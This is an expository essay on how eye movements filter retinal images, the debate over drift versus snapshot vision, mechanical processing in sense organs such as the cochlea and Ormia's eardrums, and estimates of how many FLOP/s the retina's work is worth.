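Rucci and Victor, in *Modeling Emmetropization in an Incessantly Moving Eye*, use this formula to ask whether flicker helps a growing eye come into focus. When ω is much larger than Dk², the first term in the denominator hardly matters and G is about 2Dk²/ω². If the image has power A/k² at spatial frequency k, the power of the flicker is

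(A/k²) × (2Dk²/ω²) = 2AD/ω²

The flicker's power no longer depends on spatial frequency, so the flicker is white across space, but slow flicker still has more power than fast flicker.

The cancellation stops near k_c = √(ω/D), where Dk² equals ω. Keeping both terms in the denominator gives

flicker power = (2AD/ω²) / (1 + (k/k_c)⁴)

The power is 94% of its flat level at half the cut-off frequency, 50% at the cut-off, and 6% at twice the cut-off. Very fine stripes pass over the receptor so quickly that most of their power goes into faster flicker.

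Rucci and Victor (2018) show that the whitened band stays narrow when the eye drifts a lot. For flicker at 10 cycles per second, the formula gives a cut-off of about 17 cycles per degree if the diffusion constant is 20 square arcminutes per second, and about 5 if it is 200. The sharpest human vision reaches about 60 cycles per degree, so drift doesn't whiten the finest detail people can see.

Drift moves some of the image's power from steady light into flicker but removes none of it. The steady part still consists mostly of coarse structure, and it disappears only because neurons respond weakly to steady light. In *The visual system does not operate like a camera*, Rucci, Ahissar and colleagues (2025) write that eye movements discard redundant information "before any neural processing". That slightly overstates what the movements do, because neurons discard the information after the movements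 have separated it from the rest of the signal.

Real drift is only approximately Brownian, so in *Temporal encoding of spatial information during active visual fixation* (2012), Kuang, Poletti, Victor and Rucci tested the idea with eye movements recorded while people looked at photographs of natural scenes. They reconstructed the moving image on the retina and found that, at the flicker frequencies ganglion cells respond to best, its power was roughly equal across a broad band of spatial frequencies. The standard theory had attributed this equalization to the retina's centre-surround filters.

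Drift can whiten the light reaching the retina, but some retinal cells can then put redundancy back into the output. Kuang and colleagues found in simulations that an edge drifting across several receptive fields makes the cells fire together, which they took to be a first step in detecting edges. This shared firing is also a correlation between cells, like the one Karamanlis and colleagues found in marmosets.

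### What happens when the image stops moving

If people use this flicker, holding the image still on the retina should hurt their vision for fine detail in particular. Experiments in the 1960s and 1970s seemed to show the reverse, with the largest losses for coarse patterns. But the equipment could only stabilise the image for long unbroken periods, which tired the observers and made everything fade.

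In *Miniature eye movements enhance fine spatial detail* (2007), Rucci, Iovin and colleagues used a display that tracked the eye and could keep an image still on the retina during a single fixation. Six people made a saccade to a marked spot, where a striped pattern appeared, and reported which way it tilted. In randomly mixed trials, the pattern either stayed still on the screen, so that drift moved it across the retina as usual, or moved with the eye. The experimenters set the pattern's contrast for each person so that they got about 75% right with normal motion.

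The stripes were either fine (11 cycles per degree) with coarse visual noise over them, or coarse (4 cycles per degree) with fine noise. Stabilisation lowered the share of correct answers by more than 16% for the fine stripes but made no difference for the coarse ones. The team's reconstruction of the retinal input explains why. Normal drift gave the flicker a signal-to-noise ratio about 21 times that of the still picture for the fine stripes, but only a third of the still picture's ratio for the coarse ones.

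Two further tests suggest that the equipment did not cause the drop in performance. Two observers did as well as with normal motion when the experimenters allowed motion only across the stripes, but their performance stayed low with motion only along the stripes, which makes only the noise flicker. For one of these observers, the experimenters also stabilised the pattern and then moved it along a previously recorded drift path. This restored normal performance, so the motion on the retina mattered rather than the act of moving the eye.

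In Intoy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Consequences of eye movements for spatial selectivity*, seven people looked at stripes of 16 cycles per degree while the display reduced or exaggerated the motion on the retina. Contrast sensitivity, which is higher the fainter the stripes a person can make out, was best with normal motion:

| Motion on the retina | Change in contrast sensitivity |
|---|---|
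| None (as far as the equipment allowed) | −34% |
| Normal | 0 |
| Doubled | about −30% |
| Tripled | −56% |

Extra motion affected the observers' sensitivity, which suggests that drift does more than refresh the neurons. Stabilising the image didn't help, as it should have if the brain relied on a still picture that drift only blurred. The formula predicts that sensitivity peaks at an intermediate amount of drift, because G is largest at D = ω/k² and faster drift pushes the power into flicker too rapid to see. For 16 cycles per degree and flicker at 5 cycles per second, the best D is about 11 square arcminutes per second, and normal drift in this experiment was around 10. The two values agree partly because the researchers chose 5 cycles per second as a frequency that fitted the data well. A better test used the temporal sensitivity of primate ganglion cells from older recordings and had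 no adjustable parameters. The strength of the flicker those cells would respond to had a correlation of 0.81 with the observers' sensitivity.

The same team also compared trials in which five people's eyes happened to drift more with trials in which they drifted less. More drift made stripes at 0.8 cycles per degree easier to see and stripes at 10 harder to see, as the formula predicts, but both effects were only just statistically significant. *Eye drift during fixation predicts visual acuity* (Clark, Intoy and colleagues, 2022) found a related difference between people.

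Observers kept about two thirds of their sensitivity under stabilisation, so drift substantially helps fine vision but is not necessary for it. Some of the sensitivity that remained may have come from motion that the display failed to cancel. Intoy and colleagues also covered the central degree of vision with a grey patch to keep the stripes from influencing the drift, so their results apply to vision just outside the sharpest region.

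### Saccades filter the image too

A saccade moves the image much further than drift does, so it produces strong flicker even from coarse patterns. Mostofi and colleagues calculated the strength of this flicker in *Spatiotemporal content of saccade transients* (2020), using recordings of people looking freely at natural scenes. For patterns of equal contrast, the flicker's power rises roughly as k² at low spatial frequencies, which again cancels the 1/k² fall in the power of natural images. Above a certain frequency it stops rising, so the flicker from a natural scene falls as 1/k², as the scene's power does. This frequency is inversely proportional to the size of the saccade.

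This implies that what people see just after a saccade should depend on how far their eyes have jumped. Li, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on nine observers in *What one sees depends on how far the eye has moved*. Each observer made a saccade of either 1 or 6 degrees across two overlapping sets of stripes and said which set was more visible. One set always had 0.5 cycles per degree, and the other had either 0.1 or 2.5. Noise covered the stripes 50 milliseconds after the eye landed, which left drift little time to contribute.

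After the larger saccade, sensitivity to the coarsest stripes was 37% higher. Saccade size made no difference for the stripes at 2.5 cycles per degree, also as predicted. The pattern was the same when four observers kept their eyes still while the display moved the stripes along recorded saccade paths. The effect on sensitivity was far smaller than the roughly tenfold difference in flicker power, probably because neurons compress large differences in contrast.

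Saccades bring out coarse structure and drift brings out finer structure, so each fixation should start with a rough view and add detail. Boi, Poletti and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences of the Oculomotor Cycle for the Dynamics of Perception*, found this order in human observers. This order gives the brain some control over the filter, because the brain can end a fixation early when a rough view is enough.

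Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories, often with the observer's head held still. *Eye movements whiten temporal power spectra during real-world activities* (Montoya, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from everyday life. Five people wore spectacles with an eye tracker and a camera that took 120 frames a second, and did ten activities for four minutes each. Without a correction for eye movements, the power of the flicker fell roughly as 1/f² with flicker frequency f. Recentring each frame on the person's gaze flattened the spectrum above about 35 cycles per second for walking indoors and above about 20 for working at a computer.

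Montoya and colleagues found a different kind of whitening, a flattening across flicker frequencies instead of spatial frequencies. They averaged the light over patches three degrees wide, which is far too coarse to show what drift does to fine detail. This flattening also begins well above the 5 cycles per second that best predicted sensitivity in the experiment by Intoy and colleagues. Errors in the eye tracking would add fast flicker too, so some of the flattening may not come from eye movements. Head movement alone may also flatten the flicker spectrum for finer patterns, since *Statistics of egocentric video during everyday tasks* reports nearly white temporal spectra at medium and high spatial frequencies in first-person video. Nobody has yet measured whitening by drift at the scale of foveal detail in people going about their day.

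### Does the brain work from snapshots?

The vision scientist Moshe Gur rejects the idea that drift helps encode the image. In a 2024 article in the *Journal of Vision*, he argued that the brain works from snapshots. When a saccade ends, the sudden stop acts like a flash, and neurons in the primary visual cortex respond with a strong burst. Each responding neuron represents one place in the image, so the brain gets the whole picture at once and doesn't need to wait for drift.

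Gur supported this by comparing the time available for drift with the time drift would need. In a fixation of 250 milliseconds, he allotted the first 80 to the burst and the last 100 to preparing the next saccade, which leaves 70 for drift. He put the drift speed at 10 arcminutes per second. For a receptive field one arcminute wide to cross a detail of the same width, the eye must move two arcminutes, which takes 200 milliseconds at that speed, longer than the 70 available.

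Rucci and colleagues replied in 2025 that nearly every number in this calculation is wrong. Drift in demanding visual tasks averages 40 to 50 arcminutes per second, and it is faster when the head is free to move. People reading an eye chart often hold a fixation for a second or longer. The brain also keeps taking in the current view after it starts preparing the next saccade.

Correcting the speed weakens Gur's argument less than it seems to, because a drifting eye keeps doubling back. With a diffusion constant of 10 square arcminutes per second, about the normal value in Intoy and colleagues' experiment, the typical displacement along one direction is √(2Dt), which reaches two arcminutes after 0.2 seconds. This is Gur's figure again. The weak step in his argument is the assumption that the receptive field has to cross the whole detail. In 70 milliseconds the typical displacement is about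 1.2 arcminutes, nearly a third of a cycle for stripes of 16 cycles per degree, which is enough to change the light at a receptor by more than the amplitude of the stripes. Rucci and colleagues point out that ganglion cells respond vigorously to shifts of a few micrometres on the retina.

The two sides also disagree about recordings that Gur helped to make. He and his colleagues found some cells in the monkey's visual cortex that respond only when a saccade lands, some that keep firing during drift, and some that do a little of both. Gur emphasises how strong the initial burst is, while Rucci and colleagues emphasise the continued firing. They concede, however, that unless the image is held still, nobody can tell whether drift or the mere presence of the pattern causes the continued firing.

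Gur also objected to the stabilisation experiments because many of them used cathode-ray screens, which flash each point briefly instead of lighting it continuously, so the image never truly drifts across the retina. Rucci and colleagues seem to have settled the point by replying that later experiments got the same results with liquid-crystal and OLED screens, which don't flash in this way.

One argument against snapshots is that people can see when two line segments are misaligned by about 0.05 arcminutes, far less than the spacing of the receptors. If the brain compared spike counts from a still picture, it would need time to collect the spikes, and the eye would drift in the meantime. Rucci, Ahissar and Burr calculated that a cell would have to fire more than 400,000 times a second to register the offset before drift exceeded it. Their figure for drift is high, but even with the slower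 drift in the experiment by Intoy and colleagues, the cell would have to fire around 50,000 times a second, and real neurons can fire only a few hundred times a second. So a count of spikes from a frozen frame can't explain the finest judgements people make, though the calculation doesn't show what does explain them.

*Seeing on the fly* (Gur, 2025) argues that cells in the visual cortex begin to respond 30 to 50 milliseconds after a saccade lands, while a code that depended on drift would need much longer. Gur also estimates that such a code would need a hundred times as many cells, because each feature would have to slide across four cells and the brain would have to average over perhaps 25 cells at each step to overcome their variability. The hundredfold figure is unreliable, since the four comes from an old model and the 25 is Gur's own assumption. Gur's stronger objection is that advocates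 of drift have described the input to the retina in great detail but have not produced a working model of how the cortex reads it.

He adds that the cortex doesn't need whitening, because its cells already ignore anything much larger than their receptive fields, which are only a few arcminutes wide near the centre of vision. That may be true, but the cortex comes after the optic nerve, so filtering there can't reduce the number of spikes the nerve has to carry. Saving those spikes was the original reason for thinking the retina whitens.

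*Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information* (2024) describes reconstructing images from the recorded spikes of ganglion cells in the primate retina. Reconstructions of flashed images tolerated timing errors of up to 10 milliseconds, while the best reconstructions of drifting images needed spike times accurate to within 2 to 5 milliseconds. Spike timing therefore carries information about a drifting image, but a reconstruction by computer doesn't show that the brain uses that information.

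The evidence fits a mixture of the two views. The burst after a saccade quickly gives the brain a usable picture, which is consistent with Rucci and colleagues' theory that a saccade provides much of the coarse information. But Gur's claim that drift contributes nothing useful is hard to reconcile with the stabilisation experiments.

### Looking at one small part at a time

Eye movements probably save much more by pointing the fovea than by whitening the image. The sharpest part of the fovea is about a degree across. Rucci, Ahissar and Burr estimate that it covers less than 0.01% of the visual field, and vision gets rapidly worse outside it.

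Seeing the whole visual field at the eye's finest resolution would require about 3 × 10⁸ samples, roughly 300 times the number of fibres in the optic nerve (about 10⁶). The finest stripes anyone can see have about 60 cycles per degree, and capturing them takes at least two samples per cycle, or 120 per degree. A square degree therefore needs 120 × 120 = 14,400 samples, and a visual field about 180 degrees wide and 120 high covers some 21,600 square degrees.

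Even with one fibre per sample, the optic nerve would need 300 times as many fibres as it has. It is 3 to 4 millimetres thick, and with that many fibres of the same size it would be about 6 centimetres thick, more than twice the width of the eyeball. More typical eyesight, at 30 cycles per degree, would still require about 80 times as many fibres. The brain would also need far more neurons to process the extra signals.

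Because the fovea covers so little of the visual field, the brain has to decide where to look. At three fixations a second, a fovea one degree across would take about two and a half hours to cover the whole visual field once. People find what they need in a few fixations because blurry peripheral vision, memory and expectations guide the next saccade. Each saccade also shifts the whole image on the retina, so the brain must account for the eye's position to relate one view to the next.

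All of this work happens inside the brain, so a component count already includes it. Foveal vision reduces the input the brain has to process, whereas the retina's circuits perform extra operations that the count leaves out. A machine that analysed the whole field at foveal sharpness would take in hundreds of times as much data as the optic nerve carries, so the brain's component count would be a poor guide to the computing power the machine needed.

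### Bees that scan and neurons that move

A bee's eyes are fixed to its head, so it shifts its gaze by moving its head and body. Bumblebees that have to tell two patterns apart fly slowly across them before choosing, and often inspect only the lower part. In *A neuromorphic model of active vision shows how spatiotemporal encoding in lobula neurons can aid pattern recognition in bees* (2025), MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues studied how this scanning might help by simulating the path from the bee's eye to the lobula, a visual centre in the insect brain.

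The model received natural images as a sequence of views, as if a bee were flying past them. Its simulated lobula cells combined views from successive moments, and their connections adjusted to the input without any reward or correct answers. The cells came to respond to edges at particular angles moving in particular directions, and different cells rarely responded to the same thing. The full model also included a simple learning stage based on the mushroom body, where bees form associations. It learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, and did better when it scanned only the lower half of the patterns, as real bees do. It also learned to recognise human faces.

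Scanning reduces the number of neurons needed because one small group of cells can examine different parts of a pattern in turn, whereas a still eye would need a separate group for each part. The number of operations falls by less, since each cell has to process every view. The model shows that a small scanning network can do these tasks, but not that bees use this network. Telling apart two known patterns is also much easier than recognising objects in a cluttered scene.

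When light hits a photoreceptor in a fruit fly's eye, the light-sensitive part of the cell contracts within milliseconds, which shifts the spot from which the cell receives light. Mikko Juusola, a co-author of the bee model, and his colleagues argued in 2017 that these twitches let the fly see details finer than the spacing of its eye's facets, which is about 4.5 degrees. The principle is like that of drift, except that the receptor moves itself.

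*Theory of morphodynamic information processing* (Juusola et al., 2025) extends this to nervous systems in general, proposing that fast mechanical movements inside neurons and at synapses help neurons take in information, keep signals synchronised and shorten delays. There is good evidence that fly photoreceptors move, and fairly good evidence that the movement sharpens the fly's vision. For the rest of the brain the theory is mostly conjecture, and nobody has shown that such movements change what neurons in the human cortex signal to one another. If they did, standard neuron models would omit part of each cell's computation, and estimates might have to assign more FLOPs to each synaptic event.

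## Do ears, whiskers and other body parts compute too?

Some sense organs change a signal mechanically before any nerve cell responds to it. A computer would need a lot of arithmetic to reproduce this physics, so someone who thinks component counts are too low might want to add that arithmetic to the total.

Zoologists call a sense organ a matched filter if it responds mainly to the few signals the animal needs. Rüdiger Wehner introduced the idea in 1987, and Eric Warrant reviewed it in 2016. A matched filter discards most of what the animal could have sensed, so the brain doesn't have to pick out the useful part.

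The housefly's eye, one of the cases in Müller and Hoffmann (2017), *What Is Morphological Computation?*, is simple enough to work through exactly. When a fly moves straight ahead at speed v, the image of an object at distance D, in a direction θ away from the line of flight, crosses the eye at an angular speed of v sin θ / D. To judge distance from this speed, the fly has to allow for sin θ. But the facets of its eye are closer together towards the front, with a spacing proportional to sin θ. If the spacing is k sin θ, the time the image takes to get from one facet to the next is

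k sin θ ÷ (v sin θ / D) = kD/v

The uneven spacing of the facets cancels the sine, so the same motion-detecting circuit works everywhere in the eye. An eye with evenly spaced facets would need one extra multiplication per facet for each reading. Assuming round numbers of 3,000 facets and 100 readings a second, that is 300,000 FLOP/s.

### The cochlea

The cochlea is the fluid-filled coil of the inner ear. Sound enters at one end and sends a wave along the basilar membrane, a strip about 35 millimetres long that is stiff near the entrance and floppy at the far end. The wave peaks near the entrance for high notes and further along for low ones. Over most of the strip, halving the frequency moves the peak by about 5 millimetres. Some 3,500 inner hair cells turn the strip's movement into signals for the auditory nerve, so the position of the active cells shows which frequencies the sound contains.

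Friction would damp this wave quickly, but outer hair cells lengthen and shorten in time with the sound, which adds energy to the wave. They amplify faint sounds strongly and loud sounds hardly at all. This helps the cochlea handle sounds over 12 orders of magnitude of intensity. The range in sound pressure is a million to one, and a digital recording would need about 20 bits per sample to cover it. *Efficient precise computation with noisy components* (Sarpeshkar, 1997) describes an attempt to imitate this range in electronics. The chip had 117 filter stages and covered six orders of magnitude of intensity.

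Sarpeshkar later estimated that the inner ear does the equivalent of at least a billion FLOP/s on 14 millionths of a watt, according to Newswise (2006). A rough calculation gives a similar number. MIT News quotes him comparing the ear to a radio with 3,500 parallel channels. A simple digital filter for one channel takes five multiplications and four additions per sample, and digital audio commonly has 44,100 samples a second, so the whole bank of filters needs

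3,500 × 44,100 × 9 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s

This leaves out the outer hair cells, so a faithful simulation would take more computation. Still, two ears at a billion FLOP/s each would add only 0.0002% to Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. If Sarpeshkar's figure were a thousand times too low, they would add 0.2%.

### The eardrums of *Ormia ochracea*

*Ormia ochracea* is a small fly whose larvae live inside crickets. The female finds a male cricket by flying towards its song, so she has to hear where the song is coming from.

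Most animals locate a sound by comparing their two ears, since it reaches the nearer ear slightly sooner and slightly louder. The fly's eardrums are only about half a millimetre apart, so the delay is at most 1.5 microseconds, according to *Mathematical Analysis and Micro-Spacing Implementation of Acoustic Sensor*. At 5,000 cycles per second, the song has a wavelength of about 7 centimetres, far longer than the fly, so her body casts almost no sound shadow. *Directional hearing*, a review of hearing in insects, gives about 1 decibel as the smallest difference in loudness that insects can reliably use. A large moth's body can create a difference of 40 decibels between its ears when it hears a bat's ultrasound, while *Ormia*'s body creates at most 1 decibel.

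The fly's eardrums, however, are joined by a bridge that pivots in the middle like a seesaw. In 1995 Miles and colleagues modelled them as two masses on springs, with the bridge as a third spring between them. *A Low-Frequency Multi-Band Piezoelectric MEMS Acoustic Sensor Inspired by Ormia ochracea* sets out the equations. Suppose the eardrums are identical, with mass m, damping C and stiffness K, and the bridge has damping C₃ and stiffness K₃. The sound pushes on the eardrums with forces f₁ and f₂ and moves them by x₁ and x₂. Adding and subtracting the two equations of motion separates them into

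m s″ + (C + 2C₃) s′ + (K + 2K₃) s = f₁ + f₂

m d″ + C d′ + K d = f₁ − f₂

where s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂, and each prime marks a rate of change.

The sum s describes the eardrums moving in and out together, which bends the bridge. The difference d describes them rocking in opposite directions, which only turns the bridge on its pivot. The bridge's stiffness therefore limits the shared motion but not the rocking. The delay alone makes the difference between the forces only about 2% of their sum, but because the shared motion is limited, the rocking becomes comparable in size. The two motions then reinforce each other at the eardrum nearer the cricket and partly cancel at the other.

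*An mm-sized biomimetic directional microphone array for sound source localization* reports that the bridge increases the time difference from 1.5 to 60 microseconds and the difference in loudness from 1 to 12 decibels. Over a range of 30 degrees, the fly can locate a source to within 2 degrees, which *Left-right tympanal size asymmetry in the parasitoid fly Ormia ochracea* describes as equal to human precision. For a cricket 2 degrees off to one side, the delay in the air is about 50 nanoseconds, while a nerve spike lasts around a millisecond, 20,000 times as long. If the bridge magnifies small delays by the same factor of 40, the fly's nervous system has about 2 microseconds to work with, which is still far shorter than a spike.

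### A rat's whisker

A whisker has no nerve endings along its length, so the rat senses touch only in the follicle at its base. When the whisker hits an object, it bends and produces three forces and three turning forces (moments) at the base. The rat has to work out the three-dimensional location of the contact from these six quantities, a problem that *Demonstration of three-dimensional contact point determination and contour reconstruction* analyses.

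For a stiff, straight whisker, the distance to the point of contact would be easy to find. A sideways force F at distance r from the base produces a moment M = Fr there, so r = M/F. The same push produces twice the moment at 20 millimetres as at 10. Real whiskers taper and bend, which complicates the relation. They also vibrate when they strike something. Vaxenburg, Wyche and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Dynamic cues for whisker-based object localization* that the frequency and strength of the vibration depend heavily on where the contact is, so vibration could be another cue to distance.

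All of this gives the object's position relative to the base of the whisker. To know where the object is relative to its head, the rat also needs the whisker's angle at the moment of contact, because rats sweep their whiskers back and forth 5 to 12 times a second. The whisker muscles contain very few position sensors, and *Whisking Kinematics Enables Object Localization in Head-Centered Coordinates* discusses several proposals for how rats determine the angle. In one, the rat uses the time between the start of the sweep and the contact. At 10 sweeps a second, the forward half lasts about 50 milliseconds, so the rat would have to measure that time to within a few milliseconds.

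The whisker makes position measurable, but the brain still has to calculate it. By contrast, the spacing of the facets in a fly's eye removes a term from the brain's calculation.

### When does physics count as computation?

Counting every physical process as computation would credit a camera lens with more computing power than most people would accept. Suppose a program simulates a lens by tracing 1,000 rays of light for each of 10 million pixels, at 100 FLOPs per ray, 30 times a second. That takes 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range for the entire human brain. A more detailed simulation would take even more, although the lens itself would be doing the same thing.

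Roboticists have argued about similar cases under the name "morphological computation". *Morphological computation for adaptive behavior and cognition*, by Pfeifer, Iida and Gómez, introduced the notion to describe how a body can contribute to intelligent behaviour. A later book by Pfeifer and Bongard applied the term to processes in the body that the brain would otherwise have to perform. Supporters of the notion often cite the passive dynamic walker, a two-legged machine with no motors, sensors or electronics that walks down a gentle slope because of the lengths and weights of its parts.

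Müller and Hoffmann think this way of talking is misleading. It could mean that a good body reduces the computation a task requires, or that the total stays the same and the body does some of it. They see little reason to believe the second claim. The walker has no brain from which anyone could have moved the computation. A gecko can climb walls because of the fine structure of its feet, and without that structure it would fall off however big its brain was.

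Their argument relies on *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013), which defines computing as using a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. To add two numbers on a calculator, a student encodes them as key presses, lets the circuits change state, and decodes the display as a number. If nothing does the encoding and decoding, the circuits are just matter obeying physical laws. The user doesn't have to be human or conscious, and could be another machine. Horsman and colleagues also reject the view that everything computes, which they say is "either false, or it is trivial", because it only gives physical processes a new name. Watching a stone fall and afterwards picking a sum that the fall could represent doesn't count as computing either.

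By this standard the cochlea, the whisker and the fly's eye don't compute, because nobody encodes an abstract problem in them. Müller and Hoffmann say these body parts "facilitate perception", though they find a computational description more natural for the fly's eye than for the gecko's foot. The bodies they accept as computers are networks of springs and soft artificial arms whose movements a trained readout can combine to reproduce the behaviour of a mathematical system, such as an oscillator.

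Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) have since argued, in *When does a control system compute?*, that every control system computes to some degree, including the centrifugal governor of a steam engine. In a governor, two spinning balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up, partly closing the steam valve. Müller and Hoffmann had used the governor as a clear example of a non-computer. The 2026 paper treats the engine as the governor's user, which meets the requirement for a user without involving a person. By similar reasoning, an inner ear might compute too, with the brain as its user, although the paper is about control systems, not sense organs.

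Whether the governor computes hardly matters for FLOP estimates. A digital controller could replace it by subtracting the actual speed from the desired speed and multiplying by a constant, which takes two FLOPs per reading, or 200 FLOP/s at 100 readings a second.

### Does the process save a machine a step?

A more useful test for comparing brains with machines is whether the process removes a step that the machine would otherwise have to perform. If it does, it is fair to count the process as the least arithmetic that does the step well enough. The count therefore depends on the machine and its sensors as well as on the organ.

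The cochlea passes the test when the machine uses an ordinary microphone. A microphone's diaphragm moves with the pressure of the sound, much as an eardrum does, but it doesn't separate the frequencies. Speech recognisers commonly do that with a fast Fourier transform, which takes roughly 5N log₂ N FLOPs for N samples. Transforming 512 samples 100 times a second takes about 2.3 million FLOP/s, about 400 times less than Sarpeshkar's estimate for the ear. The ear has finer timing and handles a wider range of loudness, so the two don't do quite the same job, but the transform is good enough for recognising speech.

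Imitating the cochlea in digital hardware tends to be wasteful. *Neuromorphic Auditory Perception by Neural Spiketrum* (2023) estimates that a cochlea-based design needs about 15 times the hardware and 25 times the power of another method of turning sound into spikes, for similar precision and delay. *A FPGA Implementation of the CAR-FAC Cochlear Model* describes a digital cochlea that used a lot of power compared with analog versions, even though it had only 70 channels, a fiftieth of the ear's number. The same design is very efficient in analog hardware. Sarpeshkar (2012), in *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems*, describes an analog radio chip modelled on the cochlea that uses a hundredth of the power of a system that digitises the radio signal first. The cochlea's efficiency seems to come from the physics of its fluid and membrane, and it doesn't carry over to a program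 that calculates their motion.

A robot with microphones 20 centimetres apart would gain nothing from *Ormia*'s bridge, because the delay between them already reaches about 580 microseconds. A robot the size of the fly would need some way to enlarge the difference between its microphones' signals. Reproducing the bridge's two equations of motion digitally takes two simple filters and a few additions, or around a million FLOP/s at 44,100 samples a second. But the bridge enlarges the difference before the sensors add their noise, and later arithmetic can't recover a difference lost in that noise. This is a good reason for engineers to build the bridge into tiny microphones, as several groups studying the fly have done.

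The whisker mostly fails the test. A robot with an artificial whisker gets the forces at the base without computing them, but then has to do the same calculation as the rat. A robot that finds objects with a camera never has to calculate how a whisker bends.

An ordinary camera lens focuses light for a machine as the eye's lens does for an animal, so neither has an advantage over the other from having a lens. Without one, each point on the camera's sensor would collect light from almost the whole scene, and the machine could recover very little of the picture however many FLOP/s it had.

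## How many FLOP/s is the retina's work worth?

Estimates of the computing power needed to replace one human retina range from about 10⁹ to 10¹⁴ operations per second. The lowest is based on the computation a robot needs to find edges and movement in video, and the highest on neural networks that predict when individual ganglion cells will fire.

### Moravec's estimate

The lowest figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, starts from the million fibres of the optic nerve, each of which reports differences in light across one patch of the image or over time. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. This gives

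10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied his estimate for the retina by 10⁵ and got 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Moravec's 100 calculations are about right for a centre-surround filter, which is the difference of two bell curves. A program can apply a bell curve along the rows of an image and then along the columns. If the curve is 15 pixels wide, that takes 30 multiplications and 30 additions per pixel, so two curves and a subtraction take 121 FLOPs. His figure of ten images a second is less certain. He chose it because people can't tell separate frames apart at faster rates, but Carlsmith notes that Moravec also acknowledged that people see flicker up to about 50 flashes a second. Fifty updates a second would raise the total to 5 × 10⁹ calculations a second. Moravec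 also left out most of what the retina's circuits do, such as detecting approaching objects.

Moravec estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina's preprocessing, so the objection that FLOP estimates ignore this preprocessing doesn't apply to him. If the retina does 100 times as much work as he assumed, his estimate for the brain rises from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶, while an estimate based on counting components would rise only by the retina's extra operations.

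Moravec's figure is an estimate of the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks. It amounts to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain, which he thinks is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumes very efficient programs that do the job of about a thousand neurons at a time without modelling any of them. In another essay, *ripples and puddles*, he warns that emulating the brain in finer detail would take more computing power, "maybe a lot".

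### Counting synapses and predicting spikes

Sarpeshkar estimated the retina's work at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s or more, compared with 10⁹ for the ear. He assumed that the retina has about a billion synapses and that each performs one multiplication 12 times a second. Carlsmith found little justification for assuming one multiplication and couldn't tell where the number of synapses came from.

The two highest estimates come from neural networks trained on recordings from the retina. Experimenters show images to a piece of retina, record the spikes of its ganglion cells, and train a network to predict those spikes from the images. Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s two of these networks would use if scaled up to a whole human retina.

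Niru Maheswaranathan, Stephen Baccus and others built one of them in 2019, using recordings from salamanders. It is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Its input is a square of 50 × 50 pixels over the last 40 time steps, each 10 milliseconds long. A unit in the first layer looks at 15 × 15 pixels across all 40 steps, which takes 9,000 multiplications, 9,000 additions and one operation to set negative totals to zero. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) gives the sums for each layer:

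| Layer | FLOPs per unit | Units | FLOPs per 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18,001 | 10,368 | 187 million |
| Second | 1,937 | 5,408 | 10.5 million |
| Output | 10,816 | 1 per ganglion cell | 0.01 million per cell |

Predicting a single ganglion cell's responses therefore takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If each of the million ganglion cells in a human retina needed its own copy of the network, predicting them all would take 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is 20 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain.

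But ganglion cells that respond to the same patch can share the first two layers, which account for nearly all the FLOP/s. Baccus could imagine one network serving 2,500 cells, as many as it has input pixels. The network would then need 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 9 million per cell, and a million cells would need 9 × 10¹². This is the source of Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹³. With only ten cells per network, a typical number in these experiments, a million cells would need 2 × 10¹⁵. Carlsmith says he doesn't have a clear grip on how to choose the number of cells per network. Some sharing is surely right, since the real retina's circuits also share photoreceptors.

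The estimate of 10¹⁴ comes from Batty, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, who predicted the spikes of parasol cells in primates. Their network is recurrent, which means that it feeds its own previous state back in along with each new image. Carlsmith's calculation uses a patch of 31 × 31 pixels and two layers of 50 units. The number of multiply-and-add steps, each worth two FLOPs, is

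(31 × 31 + 50) × 50 + (50 + 50) × 50 = 55,550

(Carlsmith's total is slightly lower because of an error in the first term, but the rounded result is the same.) The network takes a step every 0.83 milliseconds, so it needs about 1.3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes one network per ganglion cell and estimates about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina. That is probably too high, because Batty and colleagues designed the network to share features across neurons. If ten cells could share one network, the total would fall to about 10¹³.

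### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the disagreement is about how often to update the calculation:

| Estimate | Updates per second | Operations per ganglion cell per update | Operations per second for the retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10 | 100 | 10⁹ |
| Sarpeshkar | 12 | 1,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Convolutional network, 2,500 cells sharing | 100 | 90,000 | 9 × 10¹² |
| Recurrent network, no sharing | 1,200 | 111,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |

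The two networks do almost the same arithmetic per cell in each update, so nearly all of the gap between them comes from the length of the time step. The gap between Moravec's estimate and the recurrent network's comes from a factor of 120 in the number of updates and a factor of about 1,100 in the arithmetic per update.

Frequent updates make sense if the aim is to predict spikes. A robot may need only ten updates a second to locate edges, but a model that has to place a spike within a millisecond needs about a thousand steps a second. The brain may use some of this precision. In the work on drifting images described earlier, the best reconstructions needed spike times accurate to within 2 to 5 milliseconds, which is finer than the convolutional network's steps but coarser than the recurrent network's.

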